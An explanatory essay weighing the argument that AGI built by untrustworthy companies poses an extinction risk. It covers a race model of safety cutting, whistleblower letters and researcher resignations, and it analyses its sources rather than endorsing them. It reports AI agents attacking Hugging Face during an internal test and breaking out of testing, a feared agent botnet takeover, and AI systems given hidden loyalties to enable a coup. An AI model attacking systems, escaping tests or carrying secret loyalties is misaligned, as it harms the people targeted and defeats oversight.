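# Untrustworthy AI companies and the risk of extinction: the arguments and the evidence

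## What the claim says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have said they intend to build one. Some researchers, campaigners and former employees of these companies argue that AGI could end humanity. They blame much of the danger on the companies, which they believe will not put safety first when it is expensive. They often also warn of nearer harms, such as lost jobs, disinformation, impersonation and the manipulation of armed forces.

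Definitions of AGI vary enough to change how close it looks. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, includes several. A 1997 definition describes AI that can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels, from matching an unskilled person to outperforming every skilled one. Other definitions are based on economic results instead of abilities, with thresholds of $100 billion in profits or 10% world economic growth. A company could in principle earn the $100 billion with systems that cannot run a laboratory, so it is hard to interpret a claim that AGI is near without knowing which definition the speaker is using.

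Three more terms come up often. A superintelligence is an AI system that is far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as such a loss, even if everyone lived. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what a user wants and the problem lies with the user.

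### The five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Companies may build AGI soon.
2. If people mishandle or misuse it, AGI could cause human extinction.
3. Preventing that takes care, and the care costs time and money.
4. The public cannot rely on the companies building AGI to take that care.
5. Nobody outside the companies makes them take it.

The conclusion is that humanity faces a serious risk of extinction because untrustworthy companies are building AGI. It depends on all five premises, and each has opponents.

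The argument depends on the word "soon" in premise 1. If AGI is fifty years away, other companies under other laws will probably build it, and OpenAI's conduct today is poor evidence of how those companies will behave. Researchers who expect a long wait reject this premise.

People who dispute Premise 2 think AGI would be safe enough, or at least survivable, whoever built it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that superintelligent machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone programs it into them. If these critics are right, a dishonest AI company is a problem for consumer law and the criminal courts, like a dishonest carmaker.

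Premise 3 has opponents on two sides. An optimist can say that customers will not pay for a system that ignores instructions, so even a greedy company has to make its system safe in order to sell it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the premise for a pessimistic reason. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. On that view, extra time and money do not improve safety unless the company spends the time not building. Trustworthiness then matters much less, because even a completely trustworthy company would kill everyone if it built a superintelligence with these methods.

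The companies mostly dispute premise 4. OpenAI's business, for instance, is controlled by a nonprofit foundation, which is supposed to ensure that "the company's mission and commercial success advance together", according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Premise 5 fails if legislators, courts or auditors can force an unwilling company to be careful. Airline passengers, for example, don't need to trust the airline's motives, because inspectors can ground its planes. Anyone who thinks existing law can do the same for AI rejects premise 5, while anyone who thinks new law could do it expects the premise to stop being true.

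The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and other critics readily accept premise 4, because they distrust the AI companies at least as much as the people who fear extinction do. But their distrust leads them away from the conclusion. They regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that AI already does, and some suspect that the companies profit from such talk.

The general case for an AI catastrophe need not rely on distrust of AI companies. Linch argues in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* that large technology companies are building systems that will outdo people at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks, that many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world, that nobody can specify those goals or verify what the systems will do, and that this can end very badly. These steps mostly fill in premises 1 and 2, and the companies' only role in them is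 to build the systems.

Every premise is uncertain, and the doubts compound. If each premise is stated without hedging (AGI does arrive soon, mishandling it does lead to extinction, and so on) and given a probability of 80%, assuming the ones before it hold, the probability that all five are true is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. So a person can think each premise more likely than not and still think it improbable that all five are true. But a 3% chance that everybody dies would be an enormous risk, and a critic who wants to dismiss the argument has to show that at least one premise is very unlikely. For comparison, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. That is one insider's judgement, which he did not derive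 from these five premises.

### Dishonest, pushed or incompetent

"You can't trust them" could mean at least three things about a company, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A company may be dishonest, meaning that its leaders hide what they know or make safety promises they do not intend to keep. Showing this requires documents, testimony, or a comparison between a promise and what the company then did. Some testimony came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which he co-founded, went to trial. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses who described concerns about the truthfulness of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The board had removed Altman in 2023, but he was back within days. The testimony is real evidence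 about Altman's candour with his board, but weaker evidence about whether OpenAI misleads the public on safety. The jury decided the case on another point.

Honest people can also give way under pressure. Each company fears that a rival will get ahead while it runs another month of tests, so each runs fewer tests than it would like. This can happen without anyone lying, so a search for lies would miss it. Better evidence is how a company acts when a competitor pulls ahead, and whether it keeps its commitments. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the idea of "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who takes in the stakes. That is a striking admission from someone inside the race,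 but the belief that companies can't slow down on their own is also convenient for executives, since it shifts the duty to slow down onto someone else.

Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was less forgiving. When he resigned in September 2026, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, publicly backed him and added that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger was candid to volunteer this, but his candour doesn't reduce the danger.

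A company may also mean well, spend money on safety and still fail through incompetence. The evidence for this comes from incidents and independent tests, and the leaders' sincerity hardly matters. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even if a safe method existed, a company would "fumble anyway". They illustrate the point with a headline about xAI, Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler around the time xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense. An obscene chatbot is far less serious than extinction, but the episode suggests that xAI released a product it could not reliably control.

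The remedies also differ. Disclosure rules and whistleblower protections, which current and former employees of AI companies sought in the 2024 Right to Warn letter, work against concealment. They do little about a race between companies, which calls for a rule that binds every competitor at once. Neither remedy gives a company the technical knowledge to make its system safe if it lacks that knowledge.

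### From OpenAI's founding to the 2023 statements

Distrust of AI companies began inside the industry. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading laboratory. In another email, from early 2016, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

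Their answer was a laboratory with no owners to profit from it. OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit free of any "need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in pledges. The founders wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They were applying premise 4 to everyone but OpenAI and presenting its nonprofit status as the remedy.

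*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both give the founders' belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In June 2026, the text on OpenAI's website lacked the word "safely". The reason for the difference is unclear, and one missing word is weak evidence about anyone's conduct.

In 2019 OpenAI said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and it set up a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. By then the founders had begun to distrust one another. Notes from 2017 record that two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted an ironclad agreement that no one person would ever have absolute control of AGI. In 2025, after tense talks with the state attorney general's office, OpenAI became a public benefit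 corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit.

Musk sued in March 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had filed too late, the Los Angeles Times reported. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claim, and Musk's lawyer said he was preparing an appeal. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. According to SFist, OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk himself had agreed in 2018 that the company probably needed major investors. This history fits financial pressure better than deceit. The founders could have been sincere in 2015 and still have found, four years later, that they could not fund the company under the structure they had promised.

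The argument reached a mass public in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It described an "out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators could reliably control, and said that nobody was planning for AI with the care it required. It also quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might at some point become important, and said that this point had come.

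One of their complaints falls outside the five premises. They wrote that decisions about whether to automate all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Better conduct cannot answer that objection, because the leaders of a perfectly honest, patient and competent company would still be unelected.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May there were 27,565. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had maliciously added false names after the letter leaked early, and that not every genuine signatory agreed with all of it. The laboratories did not pause, and Musk launched xAI the same year.

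Two months later the heads of the companies signed a warning of their own, the Statement on AI Risk, which Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May. The statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the short statement was meant to make this easier.

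The Statement is one sentence, containing premise 2 and almost nothing more. It includes no date for AGI, no blame and no remedy, and this brevity attracted signatories who agree on little else. Since then, critics of OpenAI have been able to cite its chief executive for the claim that AI could cause extinction, but the Statement does not support premises 4 or 5.

### The nearer harms

Warnings about AGI often raise nearer-term harms alongside loss of control, and four of these harms come up repeatedly. The pause letter's signatories, for example, asked about propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph as loss of control.

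The replacement of human workers is the most familiar. METR calls the effect on jobs and wages contested, and says a crucial question is whether employers will still want human labour when AGI "workers" are abundant. Disinformation is false content spread to deceive. The Week's *The god in the machine* cites a report, partly funded by the US State Department, that warns of personalised AI-generated video, audio and text that turn Americans against each other. METR gives some reason for doubt, since getting such material in front of people may be a greater bottleneck than making it. Impersonation is narrower and means using AI to pass as a particular person, for instance by cloning a relative's voice to ask for money. The manipulation of armed forces means deceiving or steering soldiers, commanders or the systems they depend on. This differs from attacking them, though the two often appear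 together, as in The Week's scenario of AGI-powered drone swarms that overwhelm military bases.

Each of these can enter the argument either as a harm in itself or as a step towards extinction. A clerk who loses her job to software is worse off whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. Treating job losses as a step towards extinction requires a further argument. One such argument is that if AI systems already run much of the economy, a misaligned one starts out with resources it would otherwise have had to seize. A forged order in a general's voice is also a serious crime in itself, and becomes a step towards extinction only if, say, it helps to start a nuclear war.

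Bales (2025) offers a more general link in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. In his model, AI brings a series of harms, such as disinformation and growing concentration of wealth and power, which worsen one another until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive, so his argument, even if correct, is not enough to establish a risk of extinction.

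Figures on lost jobs or fake videos, however bad, therefore do not by themselves make premise 2 more likely. But they may be relevant to premise 4, because how a company treats people its products have already hurt is some guide to how it will treat a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

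## The case that untrustworthy companies make AGI an extinction risk

### The Right to Warn letter

In an open letter dated 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies argued for premise 4, that the public cannot rely on the companies. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

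The signatories began by affirming AI's potential for "unprecedented benefits to humanity", then listed risks that ranged from deeper inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and they did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this. They named no company at that point, but the phrase fits OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose dismissal of Altman the previous November was reversed within days.

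The signatories also complained of secrecy. They wrote that the companies know much that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They added that, in June 2024, the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They doubted that the companies could "all be relied upon" to volunteer it, which leaves open the possibility that some could. As an example of a weak duty, TIME cited a 2023 order by President Biden that made companies disclose their development and safety-testing plans to the Department of Commerce but didn't require anyone to publish them.

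That leaves the staff as one of the few checks, and confidentiality agreements stopped many of them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish critics by withholding benefits they have already earned;
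- to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

These requests are modest. A company could grant all four and keep building at the same speed with the same tests, though bad results would be harder to hide. The signatories even accepted that once a company had set up an anonymous channel, staff should try it before going public.

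The letter discloses no specific hidden danger, and the agreements the signatories describe would explain why. Readers therefore have to take the suggestion that the secrecy hides something alarming largely on trust. The points about incentives and legal duties are stronger because outsiders can check them. OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Her statement, as TIME quoted it, addressed none of the four requests.

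### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Several researchers have left AI companies with a public warning. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 saying that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares these departures with that of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's very similar post drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg rightly warns against drawing conclusions from the difference. People find a claim more plausible the more often they see it, whether it is true or false, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

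Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

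He also argued that anyone who means to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily sure that no better path exists, according to the long translation of his post in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. On this view, a company can justify racing only by showing that slowing down or coordinating with others would be worse, which is much harder than showing that its safety plan might work.

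The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but never fake. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to the degree that would require. He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about what comes next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

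So his charge against Anthropic is a forecast, based on how he thinks companies behave under pressure and how fast he thinks the technology will move. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. In November he told the news agency AFP that this could compress decades of AI research into months and lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027 (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). If progress is much slower, companies and governments will have years to prove him wrong.

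Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him in public. One was Hubinger, whose estimate of the odds of extinction and admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence appear above. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". In one respect this makes his reply more worrying, because it suggests that more effort from the company would not fix the problem.

The other was Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on how to oversee AI systems and stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. He added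 that nobody yet knows how to align these systems reliably and existing methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reported. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

This testimony is only weak evidence that AI will kill people. Hubinger's figure is his own judgement, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the odds far lower. People who choose to work on AI safety are also more likely than most to worry about AI, though they are not alone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Marks's remark about senior staff would be important if true, but outsiders cannot check what executives say in private.

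The testimony is much better evidence about why people keep building something they fear, because it comes from the people building it. Coxon and Marks gave the same explanation, which doesn't involve lying or indifference to human life.

Anthropic responded that it builds "models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to TechCentral.ie. That may be true, but Coxon could accept it without changing his mind, since the strongest safeguards in an industry can still be too weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but doubted his forecasts and thought it irresponsible to predict armageddon.

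Both supporters and critics have called Coxon a whistleblower. He rejects the word because he revealed no company secrets and thinks he only repeated in public what AI researchers tell each other privately. The Right to Warn signatories wanted protection for people who know something the public doesn't, whereas Coxon objects that the companies are going ahead even though the essential facts are already known.

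He left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have vested, but he kept his stake in OpenAI, which he described at Stanford University in November as "blood money". After some ridicule, he promised to donate its full value to AI safety organisations. The stake does little to discredit his accusation that OpenAI is reckless, because a shareholder does not obviously gain by making it.

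Later in November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Coxon said outside its headquarters that it was "really insane that for-profit companies are the ones building this technology". Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he had considered moving to safety research at Anthropic before he left, but said that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race".

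### How a race makes honest companies careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what such a race could do to careful people. Their model is short enough to follow in full:

- Each team has a capability *c* for building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
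- With probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety, the AI is a success. With probability 1 − *s* there is a disaster.
- Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know their own and each other's capabilities, and one leads by an amount *D*. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team has to set its own safety below *s* − *D* to overtake, and can then expect a payoff of just under *s* − *D*. If it doesn't try to overtake, the leader wins, and the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance of a success multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to it. Not overtaking is at least as good whenever *s* − *D* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s*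 ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as *D*/*e*, capped at 1, without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0 |

For example, at an enmity of 0.4, the second team expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it stays behind and just under 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by cutting safety.

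No team in this model lies, and every team wants to avoid disaster. The leading team would choose complete safety if it were alone. It gives up most of that safety because of what the second team would otherwise do, and when enmity is high, it runs an 80% risk of an outcome it ranks at the bottom. If real companies are in anything like this position, replacing a dishonest chief executive with an honest one would not help much.

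When teams' capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk of disaster. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a probability of disaster of two in three for two teams and five in six for five. They were surprised to find that knowing capabilities also raises the risk. If no team knows any capability, even its own, the probabilities fall to one in two and four in five. A team that knows a rival is close behind has an added reason to cut corners.

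This is in tension with demands for openness, because every company can learn from published capability scores how close its rivals are. But the Right to Warn signatories mainly wanted information about risks to reach people who could act on it, and Armstrong and colleagues included no such people in their model. A regulator who can see a company's level of safety and insist on a higher one makes the race very different from the one they modelled.

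The model has other omissions, some of which Armstrong and colleagues list themselves. Teams might have only a fuzzy idea of one another's capabilities, some might hate each other more than others do, and they might be unsure how safe any team is. The model also lacks customers, courts and insurers, and gives everything to whoever finishes first. It assumes that safety work only slows a team down. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic dispute that assumption, Nolan reported, saying that more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be more severe when they don't. If safety work improved a company's product, the company would have less reason to skimp on it.

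The model does not specify how bad the "disaster" would be, so it cannot show that a race would kill everyone rather than, say, wreck an economy. It also assumes that a team that chooses complete safety never causes a disaster, which Yudkowsky and Soares would deny for any team using today's methods. No one can measure *D* or *e* for real companies, so 0.8 is an illustration, not an estimate. The model is useful for showing that the mechanism is coherent even if no team is malicious, and for showing what would weaken it, such as a longer lead or less enmity.

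The same rules also capture the reasoning that Coxon attributes to Anthropic. If the second team is reckless and sets its safety at 0 whatever anyone else does, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 can still win by keeping its own safety just below 0.2. The probability of disaster is then a little over 80%, compared with 100% if the leader steps aside. Racing is the better of these two choices, though it is still appalling. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, conclude that a company in this position should be "begging world leaders" to stop the race so that a third choice becomes available.

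Coxon wants something similar. He is fairly hopeful about agreements between American companies, and thinks incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face have made them more feasible. He is less hopeful about the rest of the world, and has suggested that preventing a global race might take measures as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

### A company's leaders could seize power

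Untrustworthy leaders could also cause a catastrophe with AI systems that do exactly as they are told. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to use it for a coup, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

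Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate. If enough soldiers refuse to follow orders, or enough officials refuse to run the ministries, the coup fails. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for this cooperation. An institution's leaders could replace staff who might refuse with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that an army or a ministry might buy it as an ordinary product and discover the loyalty too late. Or a few senior people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan and hack better than everyone else.

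Such a coup could lead to a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides, the public revolted or another country intervened. AI soldiers and police would not change sides, and could suppress a revolt indefinitely. If the regime were also so far ahead in weapons that no other country could challenge it, there would be no obvious way for it to end.

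A permanent world dictatorship would require more than a successful coup. A dictator who controlled one country and faced armed rivals abroad would be a disaster for the people living there, but most of humanity's prospects would remain. A coup is more likely than a permanent world dictatorship, and evidence for a coup should not be treated as evidence that such a dictatorship would follow.

A coup could also lead to extinction. A plotter who hands the army and the police over to AI systems has to trust those systems completely, and has removed the people who might have restrained them. If the systems turn out to have aims of their own, they will already control weapons.

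Trustworthiness means something different here, because a coup takes somebody who wants power and is willing to deceive colleagues to get it, while in the race model well-meaning people give way to pressure. Davidson and colleagues argue that there could be an opportunity for a coup, which is not evidence that any particular executive is planning one. But their argument should still matter to people who doubt that AI will ever develop dangerous aims, because a perfectly obedient system is what a plotter needs. Better alignment, in the sense of systems that reliably do what their developers intend, could even make this danger worse.

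The remedies are also in tension. Armstrong and colleagues want fewer teams, and suggest encouraging teams to merge. A single merged project would have no competitors to race, but it would leave whoever controlled it without a rival of similar power. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share frontier systems with several outside parties, and governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also call for rules against misuse and for audits that look for secret loyalties. A single project with many overseers might address both sets of concerns, but someone would have to persuade rival companies, and perhaps rival governments, to join it.

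### Volkswagen and Boeing

Yudkowsky and Soares use two examples to dispute the hope that careless companies are bad at their jobs and will therefore fall behind before they build anything dangerous. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the crashes to flight control system flaws that managers knew about and played down. Both companies "were, and remain, giants" in very competitive industries. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that pressure to bring a product to market sooner and more cheaply than competitors drove the misconduct in both cases.

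The examples do refute the hopeful reply in its general form, that careless companies always go out of business. Two large firms cut corners on safety or the law for years, paid heavily when they were caught, and survived.

The Volkswagen and Boeing cases don't show that companies win by cutting corners. Both companies were giants before the misconduct, which may have helped them survive it, and a list of survivors leaves out any company that a scandal destroyed. Carelessness may also hurt a company more in AI than in carmaking, if a system that ignores its users is hard to sell, and two cases can't settle whether it does.

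The examples also provide no evidence about extinction. Volkswagen's cars and Boeing's aircraft harmed a limited number of people, and others were able to respond. Regulators caught Volkswagen, and aviation authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, no one would be left to respond. A person who thinks AGI will be a product with ordinary faults can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the two companies and conclude that AI needs competent inspectors.

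Amodei made a similar comparison in testimony to Congress. He likened near-future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill if people design them badly or misuse them, and said that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests. Yudkowsky and Soares call the comparison disingenuous from someone who puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10–25%, because nobody would license an aeroplane with those odds. Their own analogy is open to the same objection unless they use it only to explain how companies behave and rely on other arguments for the scale of the danger.

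## Whether a careful company would be enough

Amodei thinks AI could cause a catastrophe for civilisation, yet he runs a company that builds it. He and other developers argue that somebody will build AGI anyway, and that the danger is smaller if careful people are among the leaders. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that care makes little difference, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the aims its makers want.

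### The developers' case

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He says this view led to the founding of Anthropic. The company was meant to publish safety methods that others could adopt, and to attract researchers with its good practices so that competitors would have to match those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

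Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders can't check this, and Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it. Stronger support comes from a critic, CA23 (2026), whose pseudonymous post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

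OpenAI's version of the argument relies on iterative deployment. In a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, learning from how people use and misuse each one, and giving institutions time to adjust. He thought a gradual transition would be safer than a sudden one. He also suggested that starting early could help, because there would be less spare computing power available for a sudden jump.

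Iterative deployment works if failures appear while they are still small and society can adjust before the next release. Altman became less sure of this after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. He told a podcast that developers may have to pace AI to leave "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The attack also exposed a gap in the method, which relies on learning from customers after release. The agents attacked during an internal test, and a system that breaks out of a test can do harm before it has any customers. Campaigners at ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, had objected on similar grounds to an essay Amodei published in June. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori argued that governments must restrict the development of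 powerful AI, and that restricting deployment won't save anyone.

Amodei also argues that researchers can only study safety properly on capable systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time could barely deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares using them to study alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls today's models a "gold mine". He is right that nobody can study deception in a model too weak to deceive. But in 2028 somebody could make the same argument about the models of 2026, so the argument needs a stopping point. Amodei now provides one by saying that current models are good enough to learn from and that developers should slow down while they do so.

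Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, people will also die because of a delay. That is a serious objection to a long halt and a weaker one to a short halt. People who expect extinction will answer that cures won't help anyone if AI kills everyone.

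### Asking for brakes, then asking to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They also said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

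The open letter's signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter when it had 1,224 signatures, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that he thought the careful wording let people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether the time to act has come. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also found that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

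OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which was easy because it bound neither company to anything. But their endorsement is hard to reconcile with the hope that a careful company can solve the problem by example, because more than a thousand insiders had just said that no company can safely slow down alone.

Amodei asked for the slowdown itself on 12 September. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

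1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law may forbid it.
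3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

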